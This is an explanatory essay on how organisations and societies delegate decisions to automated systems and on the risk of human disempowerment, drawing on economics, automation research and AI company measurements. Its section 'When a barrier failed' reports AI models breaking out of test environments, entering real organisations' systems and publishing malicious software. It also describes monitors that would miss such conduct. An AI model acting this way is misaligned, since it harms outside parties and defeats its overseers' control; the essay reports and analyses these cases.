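# What determines how far societies delegate decisions to automated systems, and the risk of human disempowerment

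## What it means to delegate a decision, and what it would mean to be disempowered

Delegating a decision to an automated system means letting the system make it, or letting the system shape it so strongly that the outcome depends on the system. Banks do this with loans, employers with job applications and welfare offices with benefit claims. Some societies and organisations delegate much more than others, and the abilities of the software explain only part of the difference. Economists, engineering psychologists and lawyers have studied delegation for decades. More recently, researchers studying the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether many such delegations could together result in human disempowerment, a condition in which people can no longer command resources or influence the outcomes that matter to them.

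People can delegate a decision without announcing it. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), technology executive Tony Bader describes a credit officer who opens a loan application and finds a risk score and a recommendation already attached. She reads them, agrees and signs. His other examples are a recruiter with a machine-made shortlist and a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers. All three are free to refuse, but the software has sorted the evidence and set the default before they look. A signature records who was accountable for the decision, but not what shaped it. The essay has no data on how often such officers depart from the score, so it doesn't show how large the problem is.

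### Formal and real authority

Economists already had terms for the credit officer's position. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) defined formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Their examples were shareholders with little control over their board and executives who rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but a boss who knows little about the options risks choosing something worse. It is therefore often best for the boss to approve the subordinate's choice, which leaves the subordinate with real authority.

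Their model has a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) choosing among projects whose payoffs neither knows at first. The principal learns the payoffs with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*, and each can raise that probability through costly effort. The principal's favourite project is worth *B* to her. The agent's favourite is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests agree. When the principal holds formal authority, her expected payoff is

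*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − the cost of her effort.

The term *EB* covers the cases in which she knows the payoffs and chooses for herself. The next term covers the cases in which only the agent knows them and she approves his proposal. He therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, although he never has the right to decide.

The same equation gives the value of checking, since a small increase in *E* brings the principal a gain proportional to (1 − *αe*)*B*. Aghion and Tirole had people in mind, but a scoring system could take the agent's place. If *α* is 0.9 and the system's chance of knowing the right answer rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the value of checking falls from 0.55*B* to 0.145*B*. An officer who looks less closely as the software improves may therefore be responding sensibly to her situation, rather than being lazy or deceived, and real authority passes to the software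 while everyone's formal rights stay the same. The weak point in her reasoning is *α*, because she can hardly estimate how well the system's objective matches the bank's if she has stopped checking.

Aghion and Tirole also count overload and urgent deadlines among the conditions that move real authority downward, and a loan desk with a long queue has both. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, a Bank for International Settlements study, argues that a system can also acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, while managers still sign off on decisions.

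### The stages of a decision

The loan case also shows that automation is a matter of degree. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described a ten-step scale, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts without human input. At step five the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves, while at step six it goes ahead unless the person objects within a limited time.

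A single scale cannot describe the loan desk, where software does nearly all of some jobs and none of others. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed rating four stages separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The loan software fetches the applicant's payment history and computes the score without human help. It recommends a decision, but the officer makes it and must sign before any money moves. An aircraft autopilot has nearly the opposite profile, since the pilots choose the course and the machine flies it.

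Which stage of a decision people automate affects how well they cope when the automation fails. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which thirty people ran a simulated control task under various levels of automation, which failed several times. Performance improved most when the machine carried out the chosen action, but only while the automation worked. After a failure, operators who had not been doing that step themselves recovered worse. Automating the choice among options lowered operators' workload and left them more aware of the situation, but barely improved performance. A simulator study this small cannot establish how a bank or a ministry would fare, but it does suggest that two organisations with the same total amount of automation could cope quite differently when it fails.

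The early stages of a decision deserve more attention than they usually get. If software screens out applicants before the list reaches an officer, her right to overrule it does not help them, because she never sees their files.

### In, on and out of the loop

Lawyers and soldiers mostly use a coarser vocabulary. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* sorted robotic weapons into three categories by how much a human is involved. A human-in-the-loop weapon uses force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires under the supervision of an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires without any human input.

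The terms have since spread well beyond weapons. A person is in the loop when they must approve each decision before it takes effect, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. The credit officer is in the loop, but she would be on the loop if her bank let the software grant small loans while she watched a dashboard.

Aghion and Tirole described something close to the on-the-loop arrangement, which they called "contingent delegation". The agent starts work without prior approval, and the principal can stop it later, at some loss to herself. She steps in only when she would lose more by letting the work continue. So if the loss from stopping the work grows, oversight can end in practice even though she keeps the formal right to intervene.

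The loop terms are easy to grasp, but they describe where a person stands in relation to a system, not what that person can do. Human Rights Watch itself counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the US Department of Defense should adopt meaningful human control as its standard instead of the loop terms. Among civilian regulators, the European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2026), similarly holds that the effectiveness of human oversight depends heavily on its design and on how an organisation implements it, and asks for stronger procedures where the risk to people is high.

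*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) counts an approval as real only if the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate. Otherwise the approval may become a formality, and the approver may take the blame for results she could not control. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong, makes this more likely.

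### Delegation without loss of control

Delegation is not a loss in itself. Patients let doctors choose their drugs, and ministers let civil servants settle thousands of cases they will never read themselves. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility that brings accountability with it. It draws on human organisations for the standard difficulties, such as an agent whose motives differ from the principal's. People have long lived with those difficulties and have found ways to manage them.

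A patient stays in control because she can ask for reasons or a second opinion, have the treatment changed, and go to another doctor. The same abilities give a test for delegation to machines:

1. **Information.** Can the people who delegated find out what the system decides, and on what grounds, well enough to notice a bad decision?
2. **Correction.** Can they change a decision, or the rule behind it, while the change still matters?
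3. **Withdrawal.** Can they take the task back, or give it to someone else, at a cost they could bear?

The test fits a more general account of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Anyone in control must be able to sense, decide and intervene in a working cycle, and to set new goals when the old ones no longer suit them. In the test, information makes sensing possible, correction is the means of intervening, and the ability to withdraw protects people's freedom to change their goals later.

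Each condition can fail separately. Information doesn't help reviewers who lack the competence or time to use it, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists both among the requirements for a meaningful check. Correction is impossible when the action is final. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email, which anyone can undo, with sending it, making a trade or deleting a database. Withdrawal fails when the people who used to do the work have left and nobody has trained successors.

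Correction can also fail because the organisation doesn't control the relevant settings, a situation Park calls "stacked delegation". When a bank delegates judgement to a model, the vendor has already set the model's limits through alignment training, in which developers steer a model towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm. The bank can rewrite its instructions to the model but cannot undo the training. Park tested commercial models, and versions of Meta's open Llama model from before and after this training, on 20 business decisions with two options each. The trained Llama was much less able than the earlier version to change its recommendation, even when the context gave legitimate reasons to. Part of this inflexibility is deliberate, since the constraints that block harmful recommendations also narrow the range of legitimate ones.

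The information condition seems too strict when applied to individual patients, because hardly any of them can judge a doctor's reasoning. They rely on licensing boards, malpractice courts and other doctors to do that, so it makes more sense to apply the test to a whole arrangement of institutions than to each person in it. It also matters whose control is in question, since, as Chin and colleagues stress, one party can be in control of a situation in which another has lost control. For example, a bank may meet all three conditions while its loan applicants, who never chose to delegate anything, meet none.

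### The kinds of disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes disempowerment as being unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, which is much more than losing control of one decision. Writers use the word for conditions that differ in who loses influence, how much they lose and for how long.

At least two definitions of disempowerment are in use for individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not match her values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might persuade her that the forest is scrubland, press her to rank economic needs above conservation, or draft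 a public comment that misstates her view. Deference alone does not count as disempowerment, and losing a skill does not always count. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is no more disempowered by this definition. The definition leaves out a person's wealth, rights and wider circumstances, partly because the researchers needed something they could detect in single chat transcripts.

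*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures disempowerment as what a person could have attained without an AI adviser, minus what she can expect to attain with one, both valued by her original goals. Good advice lowers this measure, even if she follows all of it. The paper's model also tracks what she could still secure by her own choices, which can shrink while her goals stay intact. The distinction between faring well and being able to act matters even more for whole populations.

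Collective disempowerment is a group's loss of influence over its economy, state or culture. It can occur without individual disempowerment, and vice versa. Every citizen could receive honest advice from an assistant while elections and wages lost their influence over what governments and firms do. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humanity as a whole could lose its influence in this way, step by step, as AI replaces human participation and without any sudden seizure of power. People could also lose influence without any machine gaining it, as in Chin and colleagues' example of courts disrupted by a flood of AI-generated fake evidence.

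Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and may grow richer, through capital ownership or redistribution, but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich, for instance because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. Hardly anyone would dispute that absolute disempowerment is bad, but relative disempowerment is more contestable, since people who live comfortably may not miss decisions they never made. Kulveit and colleagues answer that humanity would still have lost the ability to direct resources towards ends it chooses. People with little influence left would also depend on others' goodwill to stay comfortable.

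How long a loss of influence lasts may matter most. Populations have lost nearly all political influence under dictatorships and later regained it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even abhorrent past systems relied on human beings, which left people some influence over them and caused the systems to collapse eventually if they failed to support basic needs. They fear a loss that is "effectively irreversible" because systems no longer rely on people. Since nobody can observe permanence in advance, researchers can instead track whether it is getting harder to withdraw decisions from automated systems.

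### Holding capability fixed

A system's capability, meaning what it can do when allowed to act, sets a ceiling on how much people delegate to it, but they may choose to delegate less. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework written at ExxonMobil, rates an AI agent's capability separately from the autonomy it is allowed. (An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages.) The capability rating caps the agent's autonomy, and the company sets the actual level within that cap according to risk, reversibility and the organisation's readiness. The company applied the scheme to a data-engineering agent with a high capability rating and deliberately held it to a lower level of autonomy.

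*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes the same distinction with a thought experiment. It keeps the model, its tools, the computer it runs on and the user's request (a report on the economic effects of generative AI) the same, and varies the user's role from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help when she wants it, while an observer watches the agent do nearly everything.

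*From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) cites research showing that a manager may decline to delegate decisions to an AI even when it is more accurate, because delegating would weaken the staff's reasons to invest in their own judgement.

The question is why one organisation or society cedes more decisions than another when both have access to the same systems. Holding capability fixed simplifies the comparison, but capability is rarely fixed in real cases. In Aghion and Tirole's equation, checking a system becomes less valuable as the system becomes more capable, so a rise in capability can shift real authority even when no one has changed the system's permissions.

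## What AI agents can do and what people let them do

Coding agents leave a record of every step they take and of every time a person approves or stops them. This makes software development the easiest place to compare what agents can do with what people let them do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares the two for agents built on Claude, the company's family of AI models.

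The researchers drew on two sources. The first was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where they could follow whole sessions and see when the agent started, when it stopped and who stopped it. The second was the interface through which other companies build Claude into their products. It covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but there the researchers could see only single actions, known as tool calls, such as running a program or sending a message. They sampled 998,481 of these. For privacy reasons they could not read the underlying data, so Claude classified it and they checked its answers against internal data where they could.

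### How much autonomy users gave

The study measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn runs from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the period, but the longest turns grew longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose smoothly, without jumps when Anthropic released new models.

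Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user turns on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. These two trends are compatible because experienced users had moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent's work, where they could stop a bad step only by interrupting.

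Anthropic takes the extra interruptions as a sign that experienced users were actively monitoring the agent. That may be right, but the company notes that these users may also have brought harder tasks, which need more correction. An interruption rate also doesn't measure how many bad steps users missed.

Some of the rise in automatic approval between new and experienced users could reflect better models, or the kind of person who stays, instead of growing trust. Both groups could use the same models at any given time, but people reached their 750th session later than their tenth, when better models were available. Those who disliked the agent may have given up long before then.

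Among the tool calls from other companies' products, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% is probably too high, because Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, and rarely made the opposite mistake. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

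A share of 0.8% still means about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample. An agent that edits a file a hundred times counts a hundred times, so the figures measure the volume of activity better than the number of deployments. Anthropic could not tell whether some of the riskiest actions were tests, or whether a person reviewed the results later in the customer's own system. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can test the output before using it, so the reassuring totals are weak evidence about agents in a bank or a hospital.

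### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concluded that there is a significant deployment overhang, meaning that systems could handle more autonomy than people grant them. Its main argument is that the length of the longest turns followed a smooth trend. If capability set the length of a turn, each new model should have produced a jump, but none did. The company suggests slower causes, such as growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements. In that case, the models could have worked alone for longer than people let them.

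The smooth trend is weaker evidence than it seems, because users take time to discover what a new model can do, so a sudden gain in capability could also produce a gradual rise. Turn length also depends on more than autonomy, since a faster model finishes the same job sooner. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, though the models had presumably not got worse. Anthropic's best guess is that the user base, which doubled by mid-February, brought in different work, and that people went from holiday hobby projects back to narrower office tasks. This supports the claim that capability alone doesn't determine turn length, but it also means that turn length can fall without anyone becoming more cautious.

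The company also cites its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But a more capable agent needs less help, so its improvement could explain the fall in interventions without any overhang.

METR, an outside research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. This can't be compared directly with the 45 minutes that the most ambitious turns last. As Anthropic acknowledges, the two numbers measure different things, since five hours is how long a person would need and 45 minutes is how long the agent ran. An agent might do five hours of human work in 45 minutes, so the difference doesn't by itself show that people let agents do less than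 they can.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard for letting a system work unsupervised. A user who needs 95% of tasks done properly would sensibly give the agent shorter ones, and this would hardly count as underusing it. Some overhang probably did exist, because many users approved each step while others let the same models run on their own. But its size depends on how reliable an agent must be before we say that it can "handle" a task, and the study doesn't specify this.

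### Later measurements

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

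The same study found that a typical instruction from an expert set off about twelve actions, compared with about five for a novice. So the people best able to check the agent's work let it do the most between instructions, which doesn't fit the idea that people delegate mainly what they can't do themselves. The study left out sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic says make up a substantial share of activity. People presumably decide less in those sessions.

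OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May 2026, 80.6% of sampled individual users of the company's Codex agent had made at least one request that would take a person over half an hour, and 25.6% had made one that would take over eight hours. A model estimated these times, and one long request is enough for a user to be counted, so the figures show what people have tried, not what they usually do. Within OpenAI, the heaviest 1% of daily users were running more than 60 hours of agent work a day by June, spread over several agents at once. No one can watch that much work in a day, so for much of it these users must be checking only the results, or nothing at all.

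Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes research on roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. In more than half of them, people delegated consequential tasks. That seems to clash with the February finding that most agent actions are low-risk, but much of the difference may come from counting conversations in one case and individual actions in the other. An agent that prepares an important legal filing mostly reads and edits documents, and each of those actions is harmless.

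### How product settings allocate authority

The developer of an agent sets the initial rules for which decisions the agent makes and which the user makes, and many users never change them. New Claude Code users approve each action because that is the default, and Anthropic concedes that part of the later move to automatic approval may just be people adjusting the settings to their taste. If automatic approval had been the default, new users would probably have given the same model much more autonomy.

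An approval prompt gives the user a veto over each step, but only while she keeps reading the requests. Limits on tools don't depend on her attention or on the model's judgement. An agent with no access to a payment system can't make a payment, even if it decides that it should. A sandbox is a computer, or part of one, with no route to the systems outside it. Developers often use sandboxes to give an agent a lot of autonomy but little authority over anything that matters. The agent can act without approval because its mistakes stay inside the sandbox.

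Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists many such features in current coding products, including planning modes, sandboxes and automatic review. At the most autonomous end of his scale, software continuously hands tasks from a queue to agents, and a person steps in only when something fails. He calls this "management by exception".

Agents can also return decisions to users. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and Anthropic found that it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval before acting. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so how much the user decides depends partly on the developer's training. That training helps only when the model treats something as uncertain, and Anthropic warns that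 Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

Developers have also begun to let software approve what agents do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes figures on how the company oversees the agents its own staff use. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details. One system checks actions before they take effect, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which around 50 go to a human reviewer. Software therefore makes nearly all of the oversight decisions, and people see only the cases it ranks highest. The low blocking rate might mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

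Rules can quickly change what a system does even when its abilities stay the same. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that on August 7 the company confined its Astra model to higher-security environments because of early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. In the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training work the report analysed fell by 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of that computing power. These figures measure computing power, not decisions, but they suggest that restricting one system may move work to others without reducing the total much.

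### When a barrier failed

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It disclosed a fourth in September.

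All four of Anthropic's cases began with faults in the setup of cybersecurity exercises built by one outside partner, in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target's computers. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. They weren't told which systems were in bounds. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks that its released models have, as is standard in such tests. The models worked for between 10 and 34 hours without a message from a human.

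Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, saw OpenAI's case more as a failure of containment than as a story about an attacker, and drew the same lesson from Anthropic's. Anthropic at first took a similar view, describing the incidents in July as closer to operational failures because the models kept stating in their written reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September it still believed that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but it now also saw misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with what the developer intended. It found that the models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real and were willing to cause harm to finish the task.

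The models' different responses to the same kind of fault help to separate conduct from arrangement:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When researchers re-ran parts of the test with hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.
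- **An internal research model** first concluded that it was on a replica of the whole internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped. In most re-runs it carried on, so the good outcome may have been luck.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Researchers then altered the record to make it clearer that the setting was real. The model became readier to acknowledge possible harm but acted much as before, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.

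Anthropic also built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario and ran newer models through it. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of attempts, and its successors Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Because the setup was the same, the difference must come from the models. The rates could differ on real systems, because the copy was a simulation and the newer models' outputs described it as one before they acted.

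Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case that did not involve a misconfiguration. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, again with its safeguards off, and it took a series of unauthorised actions. This matters for ordinary use because many working agents have internet access on purpose. A sealed environment protects outsiders however badly a model behaves, but once the model has a legitimate connection, their safety depends more on how it behaves and on whoever or whatever is monitoring it.

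Monitoring may be unreliable in just these cases. Anthropic found that its new live monitors would have caught the behaviour. But a different monitor, which reads models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning would have led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

The incidents also bear on the deployment overhang. In the fourth, a test in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for at least ten hours and broke into outside systems. At the time, only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes, so agents could keep going for much longer than users generally let them. But an agent that can work for hours is not necessarily safe to leave alone, so an estimate of the overhang based on endurance or task success will overstate how much more autonomy people could safely grant. Anthropic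 considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. It also found no sign that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned task or tried to hide what they had done.

### Do organisations set the pace?

If people generally grant AI less autonomy than it could use, its effects on society may depend more on people than on the technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a similar view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than capability will. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They don't treat such bottlenecks as fixed, and want to know whether drug testing could become faster too.

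Their argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. That essay classed AI with electricity and the internet. In the newer piece, Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that agents produced.

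AI companies are a hard test of this view because they get the strongest models first. At Anthropic, Claude led about 26% of AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. IT之家 reports that Claude ran none of the measured work fully autonomously. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude models investigated how staff did each kind of work and rated how automated it was. The exact percentage is therefore somewhat uncertain, but rating errors alone probably wouldn't explain so steep a rise.

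OpenAI's figures also rose quickly. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. The first figure measures running time, which rises whenever someone starts another agent. The second is closer to a measure of capability, but neither measures how many decisions agents make. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents over the period.

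So an organisation can hand over a great deal of work within months, and Kapoor and colleagues' view would be wrong if it meant that organisations always change slowly. But AI companies face unusually few obstacles. Their staff understand the models, much of their output is code that they can test, and they don't have to wait for a supplier or a regulator before trying a new system. They also face competitive pressure. Kapoor and colleagues' view predicts fast delegation where obstacles are few, which is roughly what happened.

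The obstacles persisted even at OpenAI. Codex was available throughout the company, but the average engineer had moved most of their AI use to it by December 2025, while lawyers, recruiters and finance staff did so only around April 2026. In mid-August the median researcher used a little over $600 of agent work a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Everyone had the same employer and broadly the same tools, so the models' general capabilities can't explain these gaps, though differences between jobs surely explain part of them. People also kept the larger decisions for themselves. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents produced, and that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention.

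Agents' abilities still limited what people could successfully delegate to them. In late summer and autumn, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs for problems, but in only 25% of attempts to write the code that runs finished models for users. Organisational inertia does not explain this difference well, because researchers had already handed over both kinds of work. The difference also does not fit the division between checkable and open-ended tasks very well, because people can test code.

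We can't tell from the companies' figures how much of the growth came from better models and how much from people changing how they work, because both happened at once. The figures are also a poor guide to how fast other organisations will adopt agents. OpenAI's lawyers now do most of their AI work in Codex, but that doesn't show how many legal judgements they leave to it. Anthropic suggests that trust may build more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's output can take considerable effort.

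## When an organisation hands a decision to a machine

An organisation that uses software to make decisions has to choose whether to pay someone to check them. A short calculation captures much of that choice. Suppose a bank's software decides loan applications and gets a share *e* of them wrong, and each wrong decision costs *L*. A reviewer costs *r* per case. She catches a share *d* of the software's errors, but she also overturns a share *f* of its correct decisions, and each of those mistakes costs *L* as well. Review pays when

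*L*[*ed* − (1 − *e*)*f*] > *r*.

The numbers in this example are invented. Let *L* be 1,000, *e* 5%, *d* 60%, *f* 1% and *r* 10. On average, the reviewer prevents losses of 30 per case and causes losses of 9.5, a net gain of 20.5. This is more than the 10 that each review costs, so the bank keeps her.

If the bank bears only 40% of the loss because applicants or other lenders bear the rest, the same review is worth 8.2 to the bank, less than it costs, so the bank drops the reviewer. The bank saves a net 1.8 per case, and everyone else loses 12.3. The software is the same, but the bank decides differently because it bears less of the loss, and liability rules can change its share.

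Suppose instead that the bank bears the whole loss but the error rate falls to 1%. The reviewer now prevents losses of 6 and causes losses of 9.9, a net loss of 3.9, not counting her pay. This time the machine's capability is the reason to drop the review, and dropping it leaves the borrowers better off too.

An outsider would see a bank that has stopped checking in both cases, but the two banks stop at different error rates. With these numbers, a bank that bears the full loss pays for review as long as the software errs in more than about 3.3% of cases. A bank that bears 40% of the loss stops paying once the error rate falls below about 5.7%. Between those two rates, review is worth its cost to society, but the second bank won't pay for it.

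The formula assumes that a wrong reversal costs as much as a wrong decision. If a wrong reversal cost only a tenth as much, review at the 1% error rate would gain about 5 instead of losing 3.9, which is still less than the reviewer's pay. The values of *d* and *f* matter at least as much as this assumption, and a bank can learn them only by measuring its own reviewers.

A bank can also review only some of its cases. Suppose the software errs in 1% of cases overall but in 8% of an identifiable tenth of them. Reviewing that tenth gains 38.8 per case, so the bank should keep a smaller team to review it. This works only if the software or a person can identify which cases are doubtful.

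As machines get cheaper and more accurate, checking their work accounts for more of the cost of delegating to them. Software that drafts a safety report for almost nothing saves little if an engineer must then spend a week confirming it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the cost of human verification as the deciding factor in whether people stay actively involved in the work. Tomašev and colleagues point out that rigorous monitoring of critical work is expensive enough that using a human could be cheaper.

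### The employee who does the checking

When a bank checks a machine's decision, an employee does the checking, and she bears only part of the bank's loss from an error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and check the result. The value of checking to her is the AI's error rate, times her chance of noticing an error, times her gain from correcting it, minus the effort of checking. This is the review formula with her stake in place of the bank's, except that in this model she never overturns a correct result.

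In the paper's example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to her employer. She will therefore tend to stop checking sooner than her employer would like, even if she is diligent and judges the AI's accuracy correctly.

The model also predicts abrupt changes. At any given level of checking, the worker's payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the share of tasks she hands over, so her best choice is to hand over all of them or none. A slightly better AI, or a slightly weaker ability to spot errors, can switch her from one to the other. A manager might still see only a gradual decline in checking, since workers with different skills would switch at different times. The model covers a single task with no memory, so it leaves out a worker's reputation, which may keep many people careful.

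*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), an MIT study of more than 20 companies, describes the same incentive in offices. According to the study, generative AI creates a moral hazard because a worker can produce impressive-looking analysis she barely understands, and any error is unlikely to be traced back to her. Armstrong and Shah suggest random checks, like the extra screenings that keep airport security staff attentive. In the formula, such checks raise the worker's share of the loss, though somebody has to pay for them.

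### What the formula leaves out

**Private information.** A reviewer may know things that are missing from the data. A hiring manager meets the applicant, and a lorry driver sees that roadworks have changed the street. Such knowledge raises *d* and lowers *f*, so reviewers' average quality is a poor guide to how well they judge cases where they have it.

Averages hide the risk of **rare disasters**. If one in a hundred errors by the software with a 1% error rate costs 1,000,000, the average error costs 10,990. If the reviewer catches disasters as reliably as other errors, review gains about 56 per case and is well worth keeping. But a disaster happens only once in 10,000 cases. A lender with 2,000 cases a year would wait an average of five years for one, and until then its accounts would make the reviewer look like a waste of money. A firm that a disaster would bankrupt also has less reason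 to insure against it, because it can't lose more than it owns.

**Legitimacy.** People may accept a refusal from a person that they would not accept from a program, and a bank may keep its human reviewer for that reason alone. At the 1% error rate, keeping her would cost the bank 13.9 per case, counting her pay. It would also make decisions slightly less accurate, including for the applicants her presence reassures.

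When a person signs off on a decision, the organisation has someone to hold responsible, which may be worth paying for even if that person catches no errors. Managers can also use software as an excuse, because they answer for advice whose limits the vendor set, an arrangement Park calls stacked delegation.

**Unclear goals.** The formula needs a definition of an error. Park notes that prudence, fairness and safety margins are hard to measure or write into a contract, so organisations have traditionally protected them with rules about what staff must not do and who reviews exceptions. If a bank counts only defaults as errors, its software can appear to improve each year while turning away more people who would have repaid. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* connects this to Campbell's law, the observation that a measure becomes less trustworthy the more heavily people use it to make decisions.

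**Effects on other decisions.** The formula treats each case separately, but one automated decision often feeds into another. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) simulated the beer distribution game, a teaching exercise in which a chain of firms order stock from one another. Overall, an AI agent's autonomy was only weakly linked to a firm's costs, but more autonomy helped the firms near the factory and hurt those near the customer. The simulation doesn't establish how large such effects are in real supply chains, but a firm that looks only at its own costs when testing an agent could miss the effects on other firms.

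### Better information, different aims

In economists' more general version of the problem, the party that knows most about a decision often wants something slightly different from the party that has authority over it. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, concluded that a boss should hand the decision to a better-informed subordinate, rather than ask for advice and decide herself, as long as their conflict of aims is not too large relative to her own uncertainty.

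Suppose that, as far as a manager knows, the right credit limit for a customer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10,000. Her best guess is 5,000, which is wrong by 2,500 on average. A specialist knows the right figure but likes lending, so he always sets the limit 1,000 too high. The manager does better by letting him decide, even though every limit he sets is higher than she would want.

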